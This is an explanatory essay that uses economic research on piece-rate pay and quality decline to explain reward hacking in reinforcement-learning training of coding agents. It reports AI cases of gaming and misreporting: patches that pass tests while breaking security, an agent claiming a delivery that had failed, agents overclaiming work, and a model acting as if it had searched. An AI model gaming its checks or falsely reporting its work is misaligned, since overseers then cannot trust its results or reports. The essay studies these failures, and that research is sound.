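# Quality decline under piece-rate pay as a precedent for reward hacking in AI training

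## Paying by the piece and rewarding by the completed task

Under piece-rate pay, an employer gives a worker a fixed sum for each unit the worker finishes. AI developers do something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developers use the scores to adjust the model. If the score depends only on whether a task counts as finished, it can fail to reflect the quality of the work, as a piece rate can. Economists have studied the quality of piece-rate work for decades. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a family of training failures that look rather like bad piecework. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the research on piece rates tells us much about reward hacking.

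Suppose a firm pays a packer fifty cents for each sealed box of glass jars that reaches the loading dock. The packer is supposed to wrap every jar in paper, which takes most of the packer's time, but nobody can see the wrapping once the box is shut. A supervisor opens about one box in fifty, and the packer earns fifty cents for each of the others whether or not the jars are wrapped.

When developers train a coding model, a language model that repairs software, they give it a copy of a software project and a written description of a bug for each task. The model opens files, edits them, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A program then runs a set of tests on the patched project. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a typical training recipe of this sort, the reward is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call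 this all-or-nothing rule the standard one for software agents. Some of the tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The rest already pass, and are there to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. Anything the tests don't check has no effect on the reward.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that had entered a coding model's training data because they passed their tests. One patch that the audit judged wrong changed the part of a login system that issues access credentials, and it passed even though it dropped the requirement of an encrypted connection.

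A piece rate pays a fixed sum for each finished unit, however long it took, while a time rate pays by the hour or day, regardless of output. *The rise and fall of piecework*, published by IZA World of Labor, reports that these were the two dominant ways of paying people in manufacturing from the eighteenth century until the last third of the twentieth. About two-thirds of blue-collar workers in the British engineering employers' federation were on piece rates between 1926 and 1965. By 2001–2005, only about 1% of machine operatives in comparable British industries received any piecework payments, tips or gratuities. Piecework is still common in garment and footwear production in countries such as India and China. Changing product lines, teamwork and the move of factories abroad all contributed to the decline, so it should not be taken as evidence that piecework lowered quality.

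The inspection rate is the share of finished units, workers or model attempts whose quality someone checks. For the packer it is 2%. Supervisors in telephone survey centres usually listen in on 5 to 15% of cases, according to the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Data Falsification Task Force Report* (2022). Researchers can also compare inspection rates within one firm. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013) follows two sets of data-entry workers, monitored at different intensities, as both move from time rates to piece rates.

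Uninspected quality is any property of the work that the payer or trainer values but that does not affect the pay or reward. This includes properties that someone checks, if the result of the check doesn't change the payment. For example, if the supervisor opens a box, finds the jars unwrapped, complains and still pays the fifty cents, the wrapping is uninspected quality.

The comparison between the packer and the coding model is imperfect because their work is inspected differently. The supervisor opens few boxes but can see everything inside the ones she opens, so a packer who skips the wrapping has a one in fifty chance of being caught. The test program checks the same narrow part of every patch, so it won't catch damage to anything the tests never touch, however many patches it scores during training. "More inspection" could therefore mean opening more boxes for the packer and writing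 different tests for the model.

### Attempt, score, update

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Together, the token probabilities determine how likely the model is to produce each possible output. Researchers call the model under training the policy, by which they mean this set of probabilities over whole outputs rather than a plan that somebody has adopted.

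A model's output depends partly on chance, so the same bug report can lead to different patches on different tries. A rollout is one try, from the task description to the final output. A coding model's rollout includes the files it opened, the commands it ran, the results that came back and the final patch. The reward is the number the scoring program assigns to a rollout.

Training repeats a short cycle. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one bug, and three of the patches pass all the tests. The scoring program gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The training software then uses a rule called the policy gradient to adjust the numbers inside the model, making outputs like the three more probable and outputs like the five less so. The adjusted model then attempts the next batch of tasks. According to *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning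 for Code Generation* (2026), training on programming tasks tries to raise the average reward over the problems in the training set and the programs that the policy is likely to write for them. That average does not measure whether the bug was fixed. If one of the three passing patches merely recognises the test and returns the expected answer, it still gets a reward of 1.

A completion reward is one the model receives for each task that counts as finished after a cursory check or none. Cutting corners can increase piece-rate pay and completion rewards in different ways. The packer who stops wrapping earns more by filling more boxes in a day. In the usual training set-up, the developers decide how many attempts the model makes at each task, so a quick, poor patch does not free up time for another attempt. Instead, the model can earn the reward on a larger share of its attempts.

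Some developers reward each test passed instead of the completed task. Under this pass-rate reward, a patch that passes 60 of 100 tests receives 0.6. This is closer to a literal piece rate, with the tests as the pieces, and as in a workshop, the pieces may differ in size. Xu and colleagues point out that one demanding test may cover one function of a program while a hundred trivial tests cover another, so a patch can score highly by passing the trivial ones.

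### Who says the task is finished

The discussion so far has assumed that a finished unit is easy to recognise. But someone or something has to supply evidence that it is finished, and that evidence is either a simple count of units, the worker's or model's own report, or a superficial check.

A bare count rewards each unit only for having occurred. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates badly designed rewards with a well-known example from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, and to help it learn, they gave it a reward for each green block it hit along the course. The best policy under that reward was to circle in one place and hit the same blocks over and over. The total was an accurate count of real hits, but it had very little to do with racing.

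The second kind of evidence is a report by whoever did the work. Survey interviewers are the clearest human case. A survey organisation that pays for each completed interview receives a questionnaire that the interviewer filled in. AAPOR describes how an interviewer might be tempted to ask the respondent for age and sex, which a supervisor can easily verify later, and make up the long and tedious sections at home. For an AI model, the report is usually its final message to the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents, models that carry out long tasks by using tools, say they did with the recorded steps. An agent overclaims if it reports work that, according to the record, it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition requires no guess about intent, and it applies even if the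 rest of the work is right. Overclaiming is a property of the report, though, and the report becomes a completion signal only when the reward depends on it, for instance when a second model grades a long task by reading the final message.

A thin check measures the work itself, but only part of it. The firm might weigh every box, which would catch a missing jar but reveal very little about the paper. Tests on a patch are also thin checks. Compared with other common ways to score a coding model, they take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, writes in *The Verification Horizon* that they "cover only a thin layer of intent". The team's procedure for making training tasks shows why. The team takes a repair that programmers made to a real project, along with the tests that came with it, and confirms that the tests fail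 on the code before the repair and pass on the code after it. This establishes that the tests can distinguish those two versions of the project, but a model in training will produce thousands of others. A wrong version that passes the tests and is rewarded is a false positive.

A single task can combine a thin check with uninspected quality. In a case from *EnvOpt* (2026), an agent had to deliver some audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on what had happened. In two recorded rollouts, the agent tried to deliver before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one rollout the agent apologised for the error, and in the other it reported that it had delivered the bundle. Both got the full reward because the scoring program checked the final state of the system and ignored the record of steps, so the honesty of the report went uninspected.

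In most real cases, both in piecework and in AI training, pay or reward depends on a report or a superficial check. Rewards based on a count alone are found mainly in textbook examples and boat races. It is therefore more useful to ask what a unit must look like to count, and who provides the evidence, than to say that "nobody checks the work", which is usually slightly wrong.

### Finding a shortcut and wanting the reward

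Reward hacking is earning high reward by shortcuts, which are outputs that earn the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Definitions in the literature mostly agree on this. For example, *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, describes an agent that obtains reward "without accomplishing the intended task". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two causes, though it notes that they overlap. The reward may be a poor statement of the goal, as when the firm pays for sealed boxes but wants wrapped jars. Or the reward may be reasonable but the environment exploitable, as it would be if a packer could send the same box past the counter twice.

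There is also a formal definition, from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Call the reward that the trainer can actually give the proxy, and the one that would capture what the trainer wants the true reward. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

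In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a proxy reward is hackable if a change of policy can raise the proxy score while making the true outcome worse. The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If it earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the second is worth twice as much to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible and the proxy is unhackable, but the kitchen may stay dirty forever. Much bad piecework resembles the dirty kitchen more than a reversal, so the formal definition is narrower than what people usually worry about.

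Usage also varies on whether ordinary false positives count as reward hacking. The Qwen Team distinguishes false positives, which come from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, for example by looking up the real repair on the internet. The distinction is sensible for anyone who has to fix the training environment, but the reward does not reflect it. A faulty patch that wrongly passes the tests and a patch that exploits a leak both score 1, and "actively" can suggest more about what happens inside the model than the score can support.

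Reward hacking does not imply that the model wants reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) states that high reward alone does not make a model reward-seeking, since a policy can earn it consistently without the model representing the concept of reward. The boat, for example, did not need that concept to go in circles. The same caution applies to current chat models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. They class this as a new form of reward hacking, but that does not establish whether the model had any concept of reward. Reward hacking is also not the same as reward tampering, in which, as Krakovna and colleagues describe it, a system interferes with the reward itself,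 at the extreme by taking over the computer and setting its own score. Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of hacking. Researchers still dispute whether trained models come to seek reward.

No one disputes that the packer wants the money. She knows what a box pays and has a fair idea of how often the supervisor comes round, so she can decide to skip the wrapping, or to do it because she would be ashamed to send out bare jars. Parts of the piece-rate record depend on workers having such motives and knowledge. IZA World of Labor notes that piecework tends to attract more productive workers, and that pieceworkers may keep quiet about a better method for fear that the firm will cut the rate. Inspection also works partly through workers' expectations. AAPOR advises that interviewers should know that someone will monitor them, but not when. A model in training does not choose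 its task, and its reward can change it whether or not it has any information about inspection.

Economists explain the loss of quality under piece rates with a model in which one person divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured part of a job. The drift towards the measured part may require only that payment reinforces some ways of working over others, by whatever means, in which case it should appear in a trained AI model too. Or it may require someone who understands the pay scheme and chooses a response to it. The question is which findings about pieceworkers depend only on reinforcement, and so carry over to training, and which depend on workers knowing how they are paid.

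## Why pay per unit draws effort away from quality

Economists analyze jobs with a measured and an unmeasured part using the multitask model, whose standard version comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Most earlier theory treated a job as a single task. A higher rate leads to more effort on that task, and the main drawback is risk, because a worker whose pay depends on results also bears the bad luck in those results. It was therefore puzzling that so many firms paid fixed wages even where they could easily count output. Holmstrom and Milgrom answered that pay also affects how a worker divides attention among the parts of a job, so a firm can't sensibly set a rate for one part without considering the effect on the others.

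One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered, so they preferred a fixed wage. Their objection depends on teaching involving several tasks, only some of which the tests measure.

### The worker's choice

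Let e1 be the worker's effort on quantity and e2 the effort on quality. For the packer, e1 goes into filling and sealing boxes, and e2 goes into wrapping the jars. To keep things simple, suppose that one unit of quantity effort produces one unit of output. The firm pays a fixed sum F plus a piece rate p for each unit. The wrapping is uninspected quality, so e2 has no effect on pay. Working also has a cost to the worker, C(e1, e2), which puts a money value on tiredness, tedium and lost time. The worker chooses the two efforts to make

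F + p × e1 − C(e1, e2)

as large as possible.

The cost function is convex, which means roughly that each extra bit of effort is harder on the worker than the last. Its lowest point is at some positive amount of both efforts. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who enjoy working up to a limit, so that the firm needs incentives only for effort beyond it. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), which tested the model in Chinese factories, mentions concern for the employer and the boredom of doing nothing as reasons to work. So a packer on a time rate will still fill some boxes and wrap some jars.

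Write C1 for the cost of a little more quantity effort and C2 for the cost of a little more quality effort. At the worker's best choice,

C1 = p and C2 = 0.

If C1 were below p, the pay for another box would outweigh the burden of packing it, so the packer would pack it. Extra wrapping earns her nothing, so she wraps only until more would become a burden. On a time rate p is zero, so she stops each task when more of it would become a burden.

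Now suppose the firm raises the piece rate slightly. The packer increases her quantity effort until C1 has caught up with p, but C2 still has to equal zero. Hong and colleagues find the effect on quality by differentiating both conditions. The condition on quality gives

C12 × de1 + C22 × de2 = 0, and so de2/de1 = −C12/C22.

Here C22 is the rate at which C2, the marginal cost of quality effort, rises as the worker puts in more quality effort, and convexity makes it positive. The sign of the answer therefore depends on C12, the rate at which C2 rises with quantity effort. If C12 is positive, packing more boxes makes each bit of wrapping more burdensome. This would push C2 above zero, so the packer wraps less to bring it back down.

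Putting this into the condition on quantity gives de1/dp = C22/(C11 × C22 − C12²), which is also positive by convexity. So quantity effort always rises with the piece rate, and quality effort falls if C12 is above zero. This result doesn't require the packer to become lazier, more dishonest or less concerned about the jars.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a worker on a fixed wage puts 10 units of effort into quantity and 10 into quality. Let x and y be the departures from those levels once the firm introduces a piece rate, and let the cost of departing be

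x²/2 + y²/2 + kxy.

The number k is C12 in this example, and it must lie between −1 and 1 for the cost to be convex. The two conditions become x + ky = p and y + kx = 0, so y = −kx and x = p/(1 − k²). With a piece rate of 3 and k = 0.5, x is 3/0.75 = 4 and y is −2. Quantity effort rises to 14 and quality effort falls to 8. Other values of k give quite different results at the same piece rate:

| k | Quantity effort | Quality effort |
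|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 0 | 13 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0 |

In the packer's job, k is positive because wrapping and sealing compete for the same hands and hours. With k = 0.5, she would stop at 13 units of quantity effort if she refused to let quality effort fall below 10, so one of her four extra units comes from neglecting quality. Letting the wrapping slip raises her extra earnings, net of extra effort, from 4.5 to 6.

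When k = 0, putting more effort into one part of the job doesn't change how hard the other part is. For example, a machine operator might check finished parts while the machine cuts the next one, when there is nothing else to do. A piece rate leads this operator to produce more parts without changing the effort they put into checking.

When k is negative, care makes speed easier. A bricklayer who keeps each course level lays the next one faster, so a piece rate gives him a financial reason to keep the courses level, and quality effort rises to 12. Holmstrom and Milgrom raise the same possibility for teachers. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, rewarding test results does less harm than the opponents feared, and may do good.

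The last row is close to the case where the worker has a fixed amount of attention to divide between quantity and quality. With k = 0.9, the formula would take more than 10 units away from quality, which is impossible, so quality effort stops at zero.

The value of k isn't given for real jobs, and it can change with the speed of work. A bricklayer who is already working flat out may find that levelling takes extra time, even if it didn't at a slower pace. In the example, each increase of 1 in the piece rate removes the same amount of quality effort until none is left, but this follows from assuming a constant k and a quadratic cost, not from evidence about workers.

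### Why a fixed wage can be best

So far the piece rate has simply been there. Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask what rate the firm should choose. They look for the rate that gives the largest total gain to firm and worker together, since the fixed sum F can then divide the gain between them in any way. If the firm can measure quantity perfectly and can't measure quality at all, their formula for the best rate reduces to

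p = B1 − B2 × C12/C22,

where B1 is the value to the firm of a little more quantity effort and B2 the value of a little more quality effort. In the numerical example this is B1 − kB2.

Suppose k is 0.5 and a unit of quantity effort is worth 3 to the firm. If a unit of quality effort is worth 2, the best piece rate is 2, which is less than the 3 the firm gains from each extra unit of quantity effort. If a unit of quality effort is worth 6, the best piece rate is zero. In that case, if the firm paid the packer a rate of 3, it would gain 12 from her four extra units of quantity effort and lose 12 from the two units of quality effort she gave up. Her boxes would be worth the same to the firm as under the fixed wage, but she would need an extra 6 to compensate her for the effort of producing them.

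When quality effort is worth more than 6, the formula gives a negative rate, meaning that the firm should charge the packer for each box. But she could avoid the charge by leaving finished boxes off the dock. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if workers can lower their measured output at no cost, zero is the best rate over a range of cases, not just at a single value. For the bricklayer, the formula raises the rate instead. With k at −0.5 and the two efforts worth 3 and 2, the firm should pay 4, more than the extra bricks alone are worth to it, because faster work also brings better work.

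Holmström (2016) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that a firm can encourage hard-to-measure work in two ways. It can pay for whatever poor measure of quality it has, or it can lower the reward for quantity, so that the worker gives up less pay by taking care. A firm with no measure of quality has only the second option, however accurately it counts the units.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, in a model of a home renovation, the best contract has no incentive pay, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't. An hour spent on one is as pleasant or tiring for the contractor as an hour spent on the other. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works for as long as the work is pleasant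 and is willing to divide the hours however the owner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail. The contractor then puts all the attention into speed, and a job done with no attention to the unmeasured things is worth nothing to the owner. A penalty for finishing on time would be no better.

The contractor goes from dividing time sensibly to neglecting quality entirely because of the assumption that the contractor is exactly indifferent between the two uses of time. A contractor who liked doing neat work for its own sake would respond to a small bonus by doing somewhat less careful work, but wouldn't give up on quality altogether. The prediction that a bonus shifts effort away from quality is therefore more believable than the predicted size of the shift.

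To support their theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would void the incentive clause. They add that piece rates were relatively rare in manufacturing when they wrote, and that firms using them often monitored quality carefully. These observations fit the theory, but Holmstrom and Milgrom built it to explain facts of this kind, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be.

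Another remedy is to split the job, so that one person does the work the firm can measure and someone else does the rest on a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this can work well, because the firm can then reward the measurable work strongly without drawing anyone away from the rest. They doubt that it helps much with piecework, where a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. If one packer wrapped jars and another sealed boxes, a wrapper paid per jar could still wrap badly.

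### Paying for things that have no value

The problem in the packer's case is that the count, though accurate, is incomplete. A count can also include things that nobody wants. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (George Baker, 1992) examines pay based on a measure that responds to the worker's actions, but not in the same way as the value of the work does.

Holmström presents the idea as a variant of the multitask model. Suppose the firm's value is v1 × e1 + v2 × e2 and the performance measure is m1 × e1 + m2 × e2, where e1 and e2 are the worker's effort on two activities and neither formula includes random error. If m1 and m2 are in the same proportion as v1 and v2, the firm can correct for the difference by adjusting the rate. A measure that credits everything at double its value needs only half the rate. If the proportions differ, no single rate can reward both activities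 correctly.

In Holmström's example the firm values only e1, the real work, but e2, which he calls manipulation, raises the measure just as much. If each effort costs the worker half its square, a pay rate of r leads the worker to put r into each. At a rate of 1, the real work is worth 1 to the firm and the two efforts together cost the worker 1, so the total gain is zero. The best rate is one half, where the gain is 0.25. If manipulation were impossible, a rate of 1 would produce a gain of 0.5. The firm therefore does best to pay a weaker incentive and accept some manipulation and less real work than it would like.

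This happened at the American bank Wells Fargo, which put strong pressure on branch managers to sell more products to existing customers. As the targets tightened, some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, since each one raised measured sales as much as an account the customer had asked for. According to Holmström, these accounts brought in about $2.6 million for the bank, which later paid $185 million in penalties.

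In Baker's slightly different original version, the worker learns something about current conditions before acting and works hardest when effort will raise the measure most, which may not be when effort is most valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that their framework also covers this case if one treats effort in each set of conditions as a separate task.

In the manipulation example, doing more of one kind of work doesn't make the other harder, as at k = 0, but the firm still loses. So when care and speed don't interfere with each other, pay per unit doesn't take effort away from good work, as it does with the packer. The firm can still have Baker's problem, which is that it pays for worthless work as well.

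### The assumptions behind the result

In the packer's case, the fall in quality under a piece rate depends on a handful of assumptions. One is that effort takes time or comfort from the worker. If the packer could fill any number of boxes and wrap every jar without losing either, she would have no reason to give up wrapping. The work doesn't have to be unpleasant, though. In an eight-hour shift, wrapping a jar may simply leave her less time for the next box.

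The two efforts also have to be substitutes for the worker, which is what a positive C12 means. For a shop, number and wrapping may be worth much more together than apart, because it has no use for a large delivery of broken jars. That affects the rate the firm should choose, but the packer's response to a given rate depends only on her own costs, because she doesn't bear the shop's losses.

Workers must also put some unpaid care into quality to begin with. If workers on a time rate did no wrapping at all, a piece rate couldn't reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that theories of a single task could safely ignore what people do without incentives, because it made no difference to the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because a piece rate can reduce the unpaid care. The model treats this care as a fixed feature of the worker, and leaves out the possibility that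 a piece rate changes how she feels about the firm, for better or worse.

Neither the contractor result nor the packer's response to her piece rate depends on risk aversion, which was central to the earlier theory.

The remaining assumption is that the worker knows the pay scheme. The condition C1 = p describes someone who knows the pay per box and weighs it against the effort of packing one. One can also read the condition more loosely, as describing where behaviour ends up but not how the worker got there. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses this looser reading when it applies the multitask model to AI.

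Human workers, at least, can divide their effort differently when they know how their pay will be calculated. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of hiding the scheme to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. In the paper's model, a worker has two tasks that the firm can measure, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the firm publishes its pay formula, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. The firm can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal its choice only after the work is finished. A cautious worker will then put effort into both tasks to reduce the risk of low pay.

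A hidden formula exposes the worker to more risk, and she will want compensation for it. Ederer and colleagues find that an open formula is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if she isn't cautious enough, or if the firm has little need for her to balance her effort between them. A hidden formula also wouldn't help with the jars as things stand, because the firm must be able to measure both tasks so that either could count towards pay. The cautious worker in their model balances her effort because she knows that there are two formulas but not which one will apply.

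## What happened to quality when workers were paid by the piece

The multitask model predicts that a piece rate will lower quality if care and speed compete for a worker's effort and pay doesn't depend on care. This is hard to test because researchers need an accurate record of quality, and a firm with such a record can fine careless workers or reward careful ones, in which case its pay does depend on quality. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, suggest that this may be why several well-known studies found no decline in quality. One way to avoid this problem is to check the work without telling the workers.

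### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues studied 126 workers at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging components into clock modules. The firms counted what each worker produced but sampled no more than 5% of it for defects, and they kept no record of who had made a sampled piece. Workers therefore had little reason to think that anyone would trace a defective piece back to them.

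Each session of the experiment lasted about three days. After a baseline round at normal pay, half the workers received a letter offering them a bonus for one day's output, and the other half received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The two groups then swapped. At one firm, where workers packed about 95 GPS attachments an hour, the bonus was 1.25 yuan for every attachment above 120 in an hour. Bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. Inspectors checked every piece, either out of the workers' sight or when the workers were off duty, and recorded each worker's mistakes hour by hour.

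The 2015 draft of the study covers 2,272 hours of work. Compared with the thank-you letter alone, the bonus raised output per hour by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Boxing one alarm offers several chances to go wrong, so the defect rate is the mistakes a worker made as a share of those she could have made. Most of the rise came from workers on a flat hourly wage, whose defect rate went up by 97%. The change for workers already on piece rates was not statistically significant. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues again find a significant trade-off only for workers on a flat wage.

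These percentages make the decline sound larger than it was. The draft also gives the average defect rates:

| Usual pay | Baseline | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Piece rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

Among flat-wage workers, the average defect rate was a third higher under the bonus than under the thank-you letter. The reported 97% is larger because the paper's percentages are differences in the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hours had no defects. Zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues first added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts for more than sixteen times as much as going from 1% to 2%, so the 97% depends heavily on how many hours were free of defects. Without logarithms, the average defect rate is still higher under the bonus than under the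 letter, but the evidence is weaker. Across all workers, the difference falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

The bonus led flat-wage workers to make about eight more mistakes per thousand opportunities. Output rose enough that the firms still got more from each hour of work, even after allowing for defects. Whether the bonus is worthwhile for a firm depends on its cost and on the cost of a faulty clock reaching a customer, which the experiment did not measure.

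The thank-you letter alone raised the output of flat-wage workers by more than a fifth over the baseline, and the regressions show no rise in defects. (The averages in the table do rise, but baseline rounds varied more in length, so the two averages weight the factories differently.) These workers seem to have been able to speed up somewhat without making more mistakes. Under the bonus, their output rose to more than 50% above the baseline, and they made more mistakes.

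The bonus hardly made the piece-rate workers any faster, so the second row of the table can't show that piece rates do no harm once workers are used to them. Their output rose by only 3.7%, and they reached the target in 31% of bonus hours, against 87% for flat-wage workers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working near their limit, which would have left little extra speed to harm quality. The estimate for this group is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial rise in defects. Their defect rate was much lower than that of the flat-wage workers throughout, but the two groups did different jobs, so comparing them doesn't show which form of pay produces better work.

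The multitask model can fit the difference between the groups only with further assumptions. In the numerical example above, each increase in the piece rate reduced quality effort by the same amount until none was left. Hong and colleagues instead assume that extra speed becomes harder at an increasing rate, so a bonus has less effect when workers already earn a piece rate.

The workers also knew the bonus would last only one day, so some may have guessed that management badly needed output that day and cared less than usual about defects. A permanent piece rate wouldn't necessarily give that impression.

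### Tree planters and shoemakers

Other evidence covers piece rates that lasted much longer, but it measures quality less directly. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, Paarsch and Shearer (2000) used payroll records from a tree-planting firm in British Columbia that paid both piece rates and fixed wages. They estimate that piece rates raised productivity by 22.6%, but that only part of the increase was valuable, because planters responded partly by planting less well.

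A seedling needs a hole deep and wide enough for its roots, firm soil around it and enough distance from its neighbours. If a planter skimps on any of these, the tree may die, and the government can fine the firm. In the 1996 draft of their study, Paarsch and Shearer report that 17 planters averaged 977 trees a day on piece rates and 614 on fixed wages. That comparison exaggerates the effect of pay, because the firm tended to use fixed wages on the most difficult ground, where planting is slower.

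Paarsch and Shearer had no data on how well the trees were planted, so in the draft they infer bad planting from a model of the planter's choice. In the model, planting a tree properly takes longer on steep or hard ground, but throwing a seedling away is equally easy anywhere. A planter on piece rates therefore plants properly where the ground is good and throws seedlings away where it is bad. The firm expects this and pays a fixed wage where cheating is likely.

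In this model, whether a planter cheats depends on how tiring it is to plant well compared with the expected fine. The piece rate does not affect that choice because it is the same for good and bad trees, but a higher rate leads a planter who cheats to plant more trees badly. In the packer's case, by contrast, any rise in the piece rate takes some effort away from wrapping.

The evidence for lower quality is therefore the model, together with interviews in which managers explained how they chose between the two forms of pay. This is reasonable evidence that the firm worried about bad planting, but it is a poor guide to how much occurred. The estimates also changed considerably between versions. In the draft, incentives account for 9.1% of piece-rate output. That is a rise of about 10% over what the planters would otherwise have done, less than half the published figure. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues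 report that a later field experiment in the same industry found similar quality under the two forms of pay.

Freeman and Kleiner (1998), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a shoe company that had long paid piece rates and switched to time rates. Productivity fell, but the company saved on monitoring, inventories, hourly wages and insurance for injured workers, and ended up better off. Monthly Labor Review's *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005), a summary of the published article, adds that the company wasted less material and spent less on quality assurance.

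The same summary points out that pieceworkers may skimp on quality, so a firm that pays piece rates needs a costly inspection system. The usual measure of shop-floor productivity doesn't count the inspectors. A factory can therefore look efficient and ship good shoes even when its piece rate leads workers to make more bad ones, because it pays inspectors to catch them.

*Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* (Helper, Kleiner and Wang, 2010) gives more detail on the company, which it calls Big Foot. When the company reorganised production, it eliminated six inspectors' jobs in each of its two plants. The cost of materials per pair fell, and profit per employee rose by about 18%. The paper uses material costs as a stand-in for work that managers find hard to observe, since better quality and smaller stocks should both reduce them. Material costs are therefore a rather imprecise measure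 of quality. The company also trained workers to do several jobs, moved to a continuous flow of production and increased its range from 106 styles in 1985 to 187 in 1996. Any of these changes might have affected profits, so we cannot tell from this case how many faulty shoes the piece rate had caused.

Helper and colleagues argue that it is difficult in practice to keep a piece rate but pay only for good shoes. Once a defect costs someone money, workers and managers put effort into assigning or avoiding blame instead of finding the cause. A worker who stops to explain a way to prevent defects also loses piece-rate earnings.

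### Better work on a piece rate

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found the opposite of what the multitask model predicts. They hired temporary workers for a two-day job preparing fundraising letters for a non-profit organisation at the University of Chicago. One group of 35 earned a flat $9 an hour. Another group of 31 earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents for each envelope, or about $10.60 an hour at the usual speed. (In the second summer of the experiment, all hourly wages were 25 cents higher.)

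The workers matched each letter to its address label, read the letter to find out what to enclose, and packed the envelope. They then had to look up the address in a long list and complete a record, so that no household would receive two letters. This step was easy but slow. Supervisors collected the envelopes every hour but left the records until the end of the day, which suggested that nobody would monitor the records as closely. Record-keeping was therefore the obvious step for piece-rate workers to skimp on.

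Workers on the piece rate made fewer mistakes in the records, averaging 0.20 per envelope against 0.49 for workers on the flat wage. Serious errors, such as sending one person's letter to another person's address, occurred about once in 300 envelopes on the piece rate and once in 30 on the flat wage. The spread of the results suggests, however, that a few very careless workers account for much of that difference. The people who checked the envelopes did not know which group had packed them.

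Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what workers inferred about their employer from the piece rate. Counting each person's envelopes takes some organisation, and an employer who can do that may well be able to check the contents too. Temporary workers have no other way of knowing how closely their work will be checked, so on this account they treat the piece rate as a warning and take more care.

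They tested the explanation in a laboratory game in which students played managers and workers. Only one manager in four could detect poor work. On a piece rate, a worker who was fast and careless earned 10 points with a manager who could detect poor work and 40 with one who couldn't. A worker who was fast and careful earned 20 with either.

In one version of the experiment, a computer chose the form of pay at random, so workers could learn nothing about the manager from being offered a piece rate. Careless work was worth 32.5 points on average, compared with 20 for careful work. In the other version, managers chose the form of pay themselves, and a manager who couldn't detect poor work had to spend 40 points to use a piece rate. A worker who was offered one could therefore guess that the manager was able to check, and careful work became the better choice, worth 20 points compared with 10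 for careless work. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues report that the laboratory results support their explanation.

A simpler possible explanation is gratitude, since the piece-rate workers earned about $1.60 an hour more. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues tested this in a further field experiment and concluded that workers' uncertainty about monitoring explained the result. Gratitude may still matter elsewhere. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Hossain and Li in which workers on a generous piece rate did better work, although their pay didn't depend on quality.

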